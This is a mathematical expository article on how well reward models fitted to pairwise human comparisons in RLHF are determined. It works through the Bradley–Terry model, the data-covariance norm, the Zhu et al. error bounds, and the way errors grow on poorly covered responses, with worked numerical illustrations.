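# Reward error measured by preference-data covariance, and its growth on poorly covered responses

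## What comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave undetermined

A reward model is a function that assigns a number, the reward, to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to human comparisons, in which a labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They fit it to score the picked response higher, then train the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its success depends on how closely the fitted reward follows what labelers prefer.

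Statistical theory guarantees that the fitted reward is close to the true reward on average over the pairs that labelers compared. When the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, the guarantee bounds a distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. The data covariance, a matrix computed from the compared pairs, determines how much an error in each direction adds to that distance. An error adds very little in a direction where the compared responses hardly differ, so the fitted weights may be far off in that direction even though the guarantee holds. Training for high reward may then lead the language model to write responses that differ in that direction.

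### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following language models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward model's data set held about 33,000 training prompts. Most of the responses came from models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the comparisons mainly covered differences between two answers from such a model.

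To turn choices into rewards one needs an assumption about how labelers choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt s and responses a₁ and a₀, it sets

P(the labeler prefers a₁ to a₀) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which equals the logarithm of the odds that the labeler picks a₁. With a gap of 0, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73 percent chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this model from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper through Springall, who in 1973 made a competitor's ability a linear combination of features, to Bockenholt, who in 1988 treated the model as a special case of logistic regression.

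Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers' inconsistency reveals the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. If labelers always chose the response with the higher reward, gaps of 0.1 and 10 would produce identical labels, and the comparisons would determine only the order of the rewards. With Bradley–Terry noise, a response that wins 73 percent of a long series of comparisons has a reward about 1 higher than its rival's. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, but they warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Real labelers are certainly noisy. Those who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, though this figure doesn't establish whether their noise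 has the logistic form that the model assumes.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze what fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers when the preferences do not follow that model. With enough data, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones on the compared pairs, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They tested this on synthetic preferences that no reward function could reproduce. The fitted rewards converged to the expected target, but after 131,072 comparisons the predicted probabilities were still off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 for preferences that followed the model. They also note that producing the better response by editing the worse one may break the Bradley–Terry assumption. When the assumption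 fails, the "true reward" in the formulas below can at best mean the nearest Bradley–Terry reward, and an estimate close to that reward can still be substantially wrong about what labelers would choose.

### A reward linear in fixed features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, supply the setting in which the average error has an exact geometric form. They assume that the reward is linear,

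r(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is a known list of d numbers, the features of the response in the context of its prompt, and w is a list of d unknown weights. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that wᵀφ is the sum of each weight times its feature.

For a language model, φ is usually the output of the last hidden layer. The model's final layer converts this vector into predictions of the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which developers replace that final layer with a linear map from the last token's vector to a single number, plus a constant.

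The linear theory assumes that φ stays fixed, but in practice φ often changes during training. Zhu and colleagues note in a footnote that InstructGPT's training could keep changing φ, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) likewise trained the whole network together with the linear layer on top in its experiments. The linear description is exact when the network is frozen and only a new final layer is trained. If the network changes during fitting, the features and their covariance change too, so a covariance computed at the start describes features that the final reward no longer uses.

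With φ fixed, write x for the feature difference of a compared pair:

x = φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀).

The reward gap is then wᵀx, and the probability that the labeler prefers a₁ is σ(wᵀx). Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the weights that make the recorded labels most probable, which is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no intercept. Zhu and colleagues restrict the search to weight vectors of length at most B whose entries sum to zero. Without the length bound, no best finite weight exists when every label along some direction points the same way, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows.

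The fitted reward then becomes the target for a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. A language model is such a rule. Training seeks a policy π with a high value of

(average fitted reward under π) − β × (KL divergence of π from the reference policy).

Optimization starts from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly moving away from it is penalized. For a single prompt, the best policy gives each response its reference-policy probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the full derivation. When β is small, the reward dominates, and as β approaches 0, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce.

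### The data covariance and the average gap error

Suppose that the data hold n compared pairs with feature differences x₁, …, xₙ. The data covariance is the average of x times its own transpose:

Σ_D = (1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Σ_D is a d-by-d matrix. Its diagonal entry for a feature is the mean squared difference in that feature across the compared pairs, and its off-diagonal entries show which features differ together. Unlike an ordinary covariance, it subtracts no mean, because the order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary. Swapping them turns x into −x, which leaves xxᵀ unchanged but would change the mean. Σ_D doesn't depend on the labels, so anyone who has the pairs and the feature function can compute it before any labeling is done.

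Let ŵ be the fitted weights and Δ = ŵ − w the parameter error. On pair i the fitted reward gap is ŵᵀxᵢ and the true one is wᵀxᵢ, so the gap error is Δᵀxᵢ. Square it and average over the pairs:

(1/n) ∑ᵢ (Δᵀxᵢ)² = (1/n) ∑ᵢ ΔᵀxᵢxᵢᵀΔ

= Δᵀ[(1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ]Δ = ΔᵀΣ_DΔ.

The square root of ΔᵀΣ_DΔ is the data-covariance norm of the error. By these two lines, it exactly equals the root-mean-square reward-gap error on the compared pairs, regardless of where the pairs came from or how noisy the labels were. Zhu and colleagues bound this norm in terms of the number of comparisons. It is measured in units of reward, so a value of 0.03 means that the fitted gaps on the compared pairs typically miss the true ones by 0.03. An error of that size changes a choice probability by less than one percentage point.

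### Errors that cost nothing

The data-covariance norm is strictly a semi-norm, because ΔᵀΣ_DΔ is zero for any error Δ, even a nonzero one, with Δᵀxᵢ = 0 on all the pairs. If no compared pair differs in some direction, the weight in that direction can take any value without affecting the fit to the labels or the average gap error. More labels on the same pairs do not help determine it. When several weight vectors fit equally well, Zhu and colleagues' procedure accepts any of them.

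One freedom of this sort exists in every set of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant c(s) to the reward of every response to prompt s leaves each gap unchanged, and *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. InstructGPT's developers used this freedom to shift the fitted reward so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. In a linear reward, any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, has the same value for both responses, so its entry in x is always zero and the comparisons don't determine its weight.

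This freedom is harmless because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy under the penalized objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the optimal-policy formula, adding a constant c(s) to the reward multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the rescaling removes that factor. Under the general test given by Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

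Other free directions can fail that test. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The feature difference is (0, 1) up to sign, so the data covariance has a single nonzero entry, for feature 2, and the weight on feature 1 is free. As long as the policy must choose between these two responses, that weight adds the same amount to both rewards and doesn't affect the choice. Now suppose the policy can also produce a third response with features (3, 0). Its reward exceeds that of (1, 0) by twice the weight on feature 1, which the comparisons don't determine. The data and the fit are unchanged, and only the range of available responses is different. So we cannot tell from the semi-norm alone whether a free direction matters.

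The same point can be shown with a graph when each response has its own reward, with no shared features. The graph has a dot for every response and a line between any two that a labeler compared. If the lines connect all the dots, comparisons determine every reward up to one common constant, which Zhu and colleagues remove by requiring the weights to sum to zero. If the graph splits into separate pieces, each piece has its own constant, and the comparisons don't determine how a response in one piece scores against a response in another. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this to rewards with shared features. Comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect, so a data set that compares poems only with other poems gives little information about how a poem should score against anything else.

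Compared pairs more often vary slightly along a direction than not at all, and the data then determine that direction's weight in principle but poorly in practice. The smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the mean squared feature difference along the direction of least variation, gives the worst case. Pukdee and colleagues generalize this eigenvalue to a quantity they call connectivity, which relates variation in the compared pairs to variation in the responses the reward will be used on. They trained linear reward layers on frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference data sets, and tested all four on pairs from one of the sets, UltraFeedback. The two safety-focused sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test pairs (3.3 and 0.85, in units of 10⁻⁴) and accuracies of 74.0 and 74.8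 percent. SHP had a connectivity of 15.1 and an accuracy of 78.4 percent, although its typical reward gaps were smaller. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2 percent, with a connectivity of 9.0. Four data sets cannot establish a trend, PKU-SafeRLHF had lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, and the test labels came from another reward model, not people. The result does show that one can compute this kind of quantity on real data and that it varies by more than a factor of ten between common data sets.

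### A two-feature illustration

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each response has two features. Feature 1 might count the user's questions that the response answers, and feature 2 the citations that it invents. The true weights are (1, −1) because labelers like answered questions and dislike invented citations. The data contain 10,000 compared pairs. In 9,999 of them, the responses differ by 1 in feature 1 only. In the remaining pair, they differ by 1 in feature 2 only.

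Under the true weights, labelers should choose the response with more of feature 1 in about 7,310 of the 9,999 pairs. Suppose that they choose it in 7,349, an excess well within ordinary chance. The fitted weight on feature 1 then comes out at 1.02. The weight on feature 2 hangs on a single label. With a true gap of 1 against it, the response with the extra invented citation still wins 27 percent of the time, and suppose that it wins here. The likelihood now favors an ever larger positive weight on feature 2, and only the bound on the length of the weight vector stops the climb. With a bound of about 1.43, slightly more than the length of the true weight vector, the fit stops at (1.02, 1). (The illustration imposes the bound on length but not the condition that weights sum to zero.)

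The data covariance is diagonal, with entries 0.9999 and 0.0001, and the parameter error is Δ = (0.02, 2). Hence

ΔᵀΣ_DΔ = 0.9999 × 0.02² + 0.0001 × 2² ≈ 0.0004 + 0.0004 = 0.0008,

and the root-mean-square gap error is about 0.028. By that measure the fit is excellent. On nearly every pair the fitted reward predicts a choice probability of 73.5 percent where the truth is 73.1, and it ranks 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs as the true reward does. Yet the weight on feature 2 is wrong by 2 and has the wrong sign. For two responses that differ by one invented citation, the fitted reward gives the worse one a 73 percent chance of winning, and its true chance is 27 percent. The two terms of the sum show how this can happen: an error of 2 on feature 2 costs the average no more than an error of 0.02 on feature 1. Remove the lone pair from the data and the error on feature 2 costs nothing at all.

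Readers who know ordinary regression have met this situation under the name of leverage. Suppose one could measure reward gaps directly, with some noise, and fit the weights by least squares. The leverage of observation i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

where X is the table whose rows are the inputs, so that XᵀX = nΣ_D. Leverage is the rate at which the fitted value at a point moves when the measured value there moves. It lies between 0 and 1, and across the data it sums to the number of weights. In the illustration each of the 9,999 ordinary pairs has leverage 1/9,999 and the lone pair has leverage 1, for a total of 2. A common rule of thumb flags any observation with more than twice the average leverage, a threshold of 0.0004 here.

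At leverage 1, the fitted value always equals the measured value. The residual is therefore zero even when the measurement is wrong, so checking the fit on the training data cannot reveal the mistake. Bradley–Terry fitting replaces the squared error with a logistic loss, which makes the lone pair harder to control because a single win has no best finite weight. Leverage usually refers to points in the data, where it cannot exceed 1. The same formula can exceed 1 when applied to the feature difference of a new pair of responses. For example, a pair that differs by 3 in feature 2 gives 9. Multiplying the formula's value by n gives the square of the coverage width, which measures how poorly the data cover a given response or difference.

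## Bounding the average error from the number of comparisons

Computing the average gap error in the illustration required the true weights, which are unknown for real data. Zhu and colleagues bound this error using only the number of comparisons, the number of features, and limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors.

### The bound for linear rewards

Let L be the greatest length of any feature vector φ(s, a), and B the limit on the length of the weight vectors. For any λ > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

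√(Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

As before, n is the number of compared pairs, d the number of features and Δ the parameter error. I is the identity matrix, and C is a constant that is the same for every data set. δ is the chance that the labels come out so unluckily that the bound fails. γ is the least slope that the sigmoid can have over the possible reward gaps:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

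The user chooses λ. Adding λI to the data covariance adds λ times the squared length of Δ to the squared norm, so errors in directions with no data also count a little. The left side is therefore at least as large as the root-mean-square gap error on the compared pairs, so the right side bounds that error too.

The probability in this statement is over the labels only. The pairs are fixed and may come from anywhere, as long as nobody chose them by looking at the labels. Apart from the λ term, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving that part takes four times as many comparisons.

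### Why the bound holds

The average log-loss ℓ(u) of a weight vector u is the mean, over the n pairs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that u gives to the recorded label. The fitted weights ŵ minimize ℓ. The proof first shows that ℓ curves upward around the true weights w, so a vector far from w can have a low loss only if label noise makes ℓ slope steeply downward from w toward that vector. It then shows that the noise rarely does this.

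The curvature comes from the sigmoid. The second derivative of the log-loss with respect to the gap t is the sigmoid's slope, σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), whichever response the labeler picked. The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is therefore

(1/n) ∑ᵢ σ′(uᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Two feature vectors of length at most L differ by at most 2L, and the weights have length at most B, so no gap exceeds 2LB and every slope in the sum is at least γ. Along Δ, the second derivative of ℓ is then at least γ times ΔᵀΣ_DΔ, the squared data-covariance norm of the error. Expanding ℓ around the truth gives

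ℓ(ŵ) ≥ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)ᵀΔ + (γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ,

where ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, at the truth.

Since ŵ minimizes the loss over a set that contains w, ℓ(ŵ) ≤ ℓ(w). Hence

(γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≤ −∇ℓ(w)ᵀΔ ≤ g · E.

Here E, the left side of the bound, is the regularized norm of Δ. The length of the gradient measured with the inverse matrix is g, so g² = ∇ℓ(w)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(w). The last step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

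The size of g depends on the label noise. Let eᵢ be 1 minus the true probability that the labeler picks a₁ if the labeler does pick it, and 0 minus that probability otherwise. Each eᵢ averages zero and is at most 1 in absolute value. The gradient is −(1/n) ∑ᵢ eᵢxᵢ, so

g² = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ Mᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹xⱼ / n².

With independent labels, the terms for different pairs average to zero, and only the diagonal terms remain. At λ = 0, Mᵢᵢ is the leverage of pair i divided by n. The leverages sum to d and the variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 1/4, so g² averages at most d/(4n). A positive λ lowers this average. A tail inequality for quadratic forms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g² is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. In this measure, each direction in which the data vary contributes about equally to the noise, whether many pairs determine it or only one.

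To finish, add (γ/2)λ times the squared length of Δ to both sides. Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the right side grows by at most 2γλB². This gives

E² ≤ (2g/γ) E + 4λB², and from it E² ≤ 4g²/γ² + 8λB².

Substituting the bound on g² gives the result. If the optimizer stops slightly short of the minimum, the same argument holds with the excess loss over that minimum as an extra term.

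In the two-feature illustration, the compared pairs have feature differences of length 1 and the weights have length at most 1.43, so no gap on those pairs exceeds 1.43 and the least slope γ is 0.156. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the tail inequality gives g ≤ 0.018, so E is at most 2g/γ = 0.23. The actual error was 0.028, about an eighth of this bound. A norm of 0.23 would allow an error of 0.23 in the weight on feature 1 or 23 in the weight on feature 2, though the limit on the weights' length already rules out an error as large as 23.

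For language models, the bound is usually too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. Suppose that C = 1 and LB = 1, that there are 33,000 independent comparisons (the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward data), and that the features are the 4,096 outputs of the last hidden layer of a typical 8-billion-parameter model. The bound is then about 3.4, but the gap error can't exceed 4 anyway when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 37 million comparisons. At realistic sizes, the bound is useful for showing how the error scales and in which norm.

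### The slope of the sigmoid and its cost

Much of that looseness comes from γ. The slope of the sigmoid is 1/4 at a gap of zero and falls off roughly as exp(−|t|), and γ is its value at the largest gap that the limits allow. In the statement of their lemma, Zhu and colleagues print γ with LB in place of 2LB. LB is the largest possible reward, but the proof needs the largest possible gap, which is twice that. The number of comparisons needed for a given bound grows as 1/γ²:

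| LB | Largest possible gap | γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 164,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million |

When the reward gap between two responses is 8, the worse one wins about 3.4 times in 10,000 comparisons. When the gap is 10, it wins about 0.5 times. Telling these gaps apart takes thousands of labels on the same kind of pair, even though they differ by 2 in reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

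The square on γ, however, overstates it. Where the sigmoid is flat the labels are nearly certain, so they are also nearly free of noise: the variance of eᵢ is exactly σ′(wᵀxᵢ). The proof above combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible noise, and no pair has both. Suppose that one keeps each pair's own slope and works with the weighted covariance

H = (1/n) ∑ᵢ σ′(wᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

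When H is invertible, the squared gradient measured with H⁻¹ averages d/n, and for small errors ΔᵀHΔ is also about d/n, with no dependence on γ. Each slope is at least γ, so ΔᵀΣ_DΔ is at most ΔᵀHΔ/γ, and the squared error has one factor of 1/γ instead of two. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) contains a finite-sample bound with this single factor, credited to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2025), but the bound also multiplies d by a logarithm that grows with n. Apart from that logarithm, the factor multiplying the required number of comparisons falls from 485 million to about 22,000 at LB = 5. At LB = 1 it falls only from 91 to 9.5, and the logarithm can cancel much of that gain.

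Results that push the slope further into the background come from online learning, where an algorithm chooses which two responses to compare in each round. The usual measure there is regret, the total reward lost over T rounds by not always choosing the best response. For linear rewards between −R and R, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

d√(RT) + d²R²/σ′(2R)²,

up to logarithms. The worst-case slope is still in the formula, but only in a term that barely grows with T. Their algorithm compares the response that currently looks best with a challenger that might be better. Whenever its estimates for the two are accurate, both responses are nearly optimal, their true gap is small, and the slope is close to 1/4. A fixed data set offers no such choice. If it holds mostly lopsided pairs, their labels carry little information about the size of the gaps, and no reweighting restores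 it.

Weighting by slope also doesn't help in the illustration, because all the true gaps there are 1 or −1, so every pair has the same slope of about 0.197.

A user can still improve on the formula for γ, because the proof uses the slope only at the reward gaps of the compared pairs. When the paired responses are similar, their feature differences may be much shorter than 2L, and the smallest slope on those pairs is then much larger than the formula's value.

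### Choosing λ

λ plays no part in fitting the reward. It belongs to the norm, and one can set it after training. For the average gap error alone it could be zero, because the gradient at the truth is a combination of the xᵢ and has no component in directions where the data don't vary. It becomes necessary when the next step inverts the covariance to compute a coverage width, as choosing a policy pessimistically also requires. An inverse exists only if the data vary in every direction. Zhu and colleagues note that λ = 0 still works if every allowed weight vector is orthogonal to the directions without data.

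Otherwise they recommend

λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n),

which makes the two terms under the square root equal. A larger λ would let λB² dominate, and a smaller one would make the inverse larger in poorly covered directions while lowering the bound by at most a factor of √2.

This value of λ marks the amount of variation below which the comparisons add nothing to the prior limit B on the weights. If the error lies along a direction whose mean squared feature difference is far below λ, its regularized norm is about √λ times its length. The right side is √2 · C · √λ · B, so the bound only limits the error's length to √2 · C · B, which B already gave us up to the constant. In the illustration, with δ = 0.05 and the slope of 0.156, λ is about 0.010. Feature 1 has a mean squared difference of 0.9999, far above λ, and feature 2 has 0.0001, a hundredth of λ.

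### One reward per response: the comparison graph

The lemma generalizes a theorem that Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 for the tabular case, in which each of d responses has its own reward and there are no shared features. The feature vector of a response is then a list of zeros with a single 1 in that response's place, and x has a 1 for one response of the pair and a −1 for the other. The data covariance becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, scaled by 1/n. Its diagonal entry for a response is the fraction of comparisons that include it. Its off-diagonal entry for two responses is minus the fraction that compare those two. For an error Δ in the rewards,

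ΔᵀΣ_DΔ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (Δₐ − Δ_b)²,

where a and b are the two responses in comparison i. The common constant that comparisons leave free appears here as an eigenvalue of zero for the vector of all ones. If the graph is connected, no other direction has eigenvalue zero, and the condition that the rewards sum to zero makes λ = 0 permissible.

Suppose labelers compare responses A and B 9,999 times, and B and C once. The graph is connected, but an error in the gap between B and C has a weight of only 0.0001 in the average, and the estimate of that gap comes from a single label. The Laplacian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue reflects this weak link, which a check for connectedness would miss.

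Zhu and colleagues point to a lower-bound argument like Shah and colleagues' to show that no fitting method can avoid the factor d/n. A standard argument of this kind starts from a set of candidate rewards, exponentially many in d, each about ε away from the others in the data-covariance norm. For two candidates, the KL divergence between the label distributions on a pair is at most one eighth of the squared difference in their gaps. Over n pairs, this adds up to order nε². Singling out one candidate among exponentially many requires a total divergence of order d. When ε² is a small multiple of d/n, the total is too small, and every method picks a wrong candidate for some true reward.

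The two bounds match in their dependence on d and n, but not on 1/γ². If all the true gaps are large, the divergence is smaller by a factor of about γ, and the same reasoning gives a squared error of order d/(γn). This implies that one factor of 1/γ can be unavoidable, but not that both can.

### Reward classes without fixed features

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that doesn't need linearity. It covers comparisons of whole sequences of actions, of which a single response to a prompt is the simplest case. The user specifies a class of candidate rewards with values between 0 and r_max and assumes that it contains the true reward. The complexity of the class, measured by its bracketing number N(ε), replaces d. A bracket is a lower and an upper function that lie within a small distance ε of each other for every pair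 of responses, and N(ε) is the number of brackets needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every reward in the class.

The proof uses a property of likelihoods instead of curvature. For any one wrong candidate, the ratio of the labels' likelihood under that candidate to their likelihood under the true reward averages 1 over labels drawn under the true reward. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 20 at most one time in 20, so a given wrong candidate rarely fits the labels much better than the true reward does. Applying this to all the brackets at once shows that, with high probability, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of the true reward by more than a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ). The true reward is then among the near-maximizers of the likelihood.

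A second inequality works in the other direction. Any candidate whose log-likelihood is within that margin of the maximum predicts choice probabilities whose mean squared difference from the true ones is of order log(N(1/n)/δ)/n. Dividing the differences in probability by the least slope turns them into differences in gaps, and

mean squared gap error ≤ c · κ² · log(N(1/n)/δ) / n,

where c is a constant and κ = 1/σ′(r_max) plays the part of 1/γ. For linear rewards log N(1/n) is of order d·log(BLn), which recovers the earlier bound up to a logarithm. For a finite list of a million candidates, log N is at most about 14.

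The bound holds for every near-maximizer, so the developer does not need to have found the best fit. It also applies to new pairs from the distribution that produced the data, whereas the linear lemma applies to the pairs that were compared. The pairs must therefore be drawn independently, not only the labels.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a version of the bound for pairs collected over T rounds. The sum of the squared gap errors is at most 2e·log(N·T/δ), where N again measures the size of the class. This bound doesn't include a slope, but a fixed constant like 2e can only be right for a limited range of rewards. Suppose two candidates assign gaps of 8 and 10 to every pair. After 100 comparisons, the labels will hardly ever distinguish them, yet the squared differences add up to 400. With N = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 45.

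Another approach to nonlinear rewards is to keep the parameters and use the gradient of the reward as the feature vector, as Zhu and colleagues do under limits on the reward's first and second derivatives. Their bound includes a term that is proportional to the limit on the second derivative and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave removing it as an open problem. Bounding the gap error directly avoids that term but introduces a complexity measure that may be very large for a neural network.

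### From held-out log-loss to gap error

Developers normally judge a reward model by its accuracy or log-loss on held-out comparisons. The log-loss can be converted into the average gap error. For a pair on which the true probability of choosing a₁ is p and the fitted one is q, the expected log-loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the label, the loss that remains even with the true reward. KL(p ‖ q) is the excess that the fitted reward adds. Zhang and colleagues show that if both gaps are at most M in absolute value, then

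(σ′(M)/2) · (gap error)² ≤ KL(p ‖ q) ≤ (1/8) · (gap error)².

The mean squared gap error over pairs is between 8 and 2/σ′(M) times the mean excess log-loss. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, the mean squared gap error estimates the squared data-covariance norm.

The conversion can be tight, as it is in the illustration. On pairs distributed like the training data, the excess log-loss is about 0.000085, and slightly over half of it comes from the one pair in 10,000 that varies in feature 2. With M = 1.02, the conversion gives bounds of 0.026 and 0.030 on the root-mean-square gap error, whose true value is 0.028.

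But nobody observes the excess directly. In the illustration, the total log-loss is 0.5823, of which 0.5822 is entropy. A user who didn't know the entropy and counted it as zero could conclude only that the gap error is at most 2.4. Sampling error also makes the excess hard to estimate, because with 10,000 held-out pairs the standard error of the mean log-loss is about 0.0044, some fifty times the excess.

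Repeated labels help to estimate the entropy, but the agreement rate alone does not determine it. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair had the same odds, that rate would imply an entropy of 0.446. If labelers instead always agreed on 45 percent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, the same rate would imply an entropy of 0.380. The difference of 0.066 corresponds to a mean squared gap error of at least 0.53, or a typical gap error of at least 0.73. A better estimate requires many labels on each pair.

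A lower bound on the error is easier to get. When two reward models are scored on the same pairs, the entropy cancels from the difference in their log-losses. If one model's expected log-loss is 0.02 higher than the other's, its excess log-loss is at least 0.02 and its mean squared gap error is at least 0.16. A user can reject a reward model on this evidence, but a lower loss than a weak model's does little to show that a reward model is accurate.

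### Conditions to check

The bounds hold under conditions that a user has to check against how the data were collected. One condition is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which some common ways of building pairs rule out. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies data sets in which a judge picks the best of N sampled responses and the developer pairs it with the worst or with a random one of the others. If the judge always picks the response with the highest underlying reward, the lower-reward response in a pair never wins, so fitting widens the gap between their rewards until some limit on the reward stops it. As N grows, the fitted gaps approach those of a Bradley–Terry reward that ranks responses in the same order as the underlying reward. The sizes of the Bradley–Terry reward's gaps depend on N and on the model that generated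 the responses, so a small average error relative to that reward is weak evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another.

The true reward must also lie in the class that the developer searches. For the linear lemma, this means that the true reward is a linear function of the fixed features, with a weight vector of norm at most B. If B is too small, the class excludes the true reward, and the step ℓ(ŵ) ≤ ℓ(w) can fail. A large B avoids this problem but loosens the bound, because γ shrinks exponentially as B grows.

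Features must be fixed and computed without error. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the case where part of the situation is hidden and a learned model has to infer it before the features can be computed. Their bound on the error in the weights, in the same regularized norm, has a sampling term that shrinks with more comparisons. Errors in the inferred features add a separate term, which more comparisons don't directly reduce.

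Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which share responses and come from one labeler in one sitting. Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to rankings split into pairs. In that version, the covariance is an average over all the pairs, but n is the number of rankings. For data like InstructGPT's, n is therefore the number of ranked prompts, not the several hundred thousand pairs they yield. Independence also fails if developers use early labels to decide which pairs to compare next. The labels are then no longer independent given the pairs, and a bound for adaptively chosen comparisons has to replace the lemma.

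## Converting average error into error on a policy's responses

The bounds on reward error in the data-covariance norm apply to the pairs that labelers compared, but a policy trained on the fitted reward generates other responses. Multiplying the norm of the error by a response's coverage width gives a bound on the reward error for that response.

### The conversion for one feature vector

Let z be a feature vector, usually the features of one response minus those of another response to the same prompt. As on a compared pair, the gap error is Δᵀz. Suppose for now that Σ_D has an inverse. It then has a symmetric square root, written Σ_D^(1/2), and

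Δᵀz = (Σ_D^(1/2) Δ)ᵀ (Σ_D^(−1/2) z).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Hence

|Δᵀz| ≤ √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ) · √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z).

The factor √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ) is the data-covariance norm of the parameter error and is the same for every z. The factor √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z) is the coverage width of z. Like Σ_D, it doesn't depend on the labels, so a developer can compute it for any response whose features are known.

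The norm alone permits no tighter bound. For any ε > 0, consider the parameter error

Δ* = ε · Σ_D⁻¹z / √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z).

The weight error εΣ_D⁻¹z / √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z) attains the bound, since its squared norm is ε² · zᵀΣ_D⁻¹Σ_DΣ_D⁻¹z / (zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z) = ε² and the reward error it produces on z is ε times the coverage width. Zhu and colleagues use this to find the lowest reward that z can have under any weight vector within ε of the fitted one. Their formula is ŵᵀz minus ε times the width. It is exact only if the weights that attain it also satisfy the limits on the weight vector. Otherwise the true minimum is higher and the formula is conservative.

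The worst case occurs only when the whole parameter error lies along Σ_D⁻¹z. Label noise spreads the error over all d directions, so for a z chosen before the labels are collected, the typical error is smaller than the bound by a factor of about √d, which is 64 with 4,096 features. For example, if all the compared pairs have the same sigmoid slope σ′ and there are many comparisons, the variance of Δᵀz is about zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z/(σ′n), while ΔᵀΣ_DΔ is about d/(σ′n).

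This reduction doesn't apply to responses chosen after the fit, because a search for high fitted reward favors responses whose errors happen to be positive. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound still applies to them, because once the norm is below ε, the bound holds for every z at the same time, including any z that an optimizer finds using the fitted weights.

### Width along each direction

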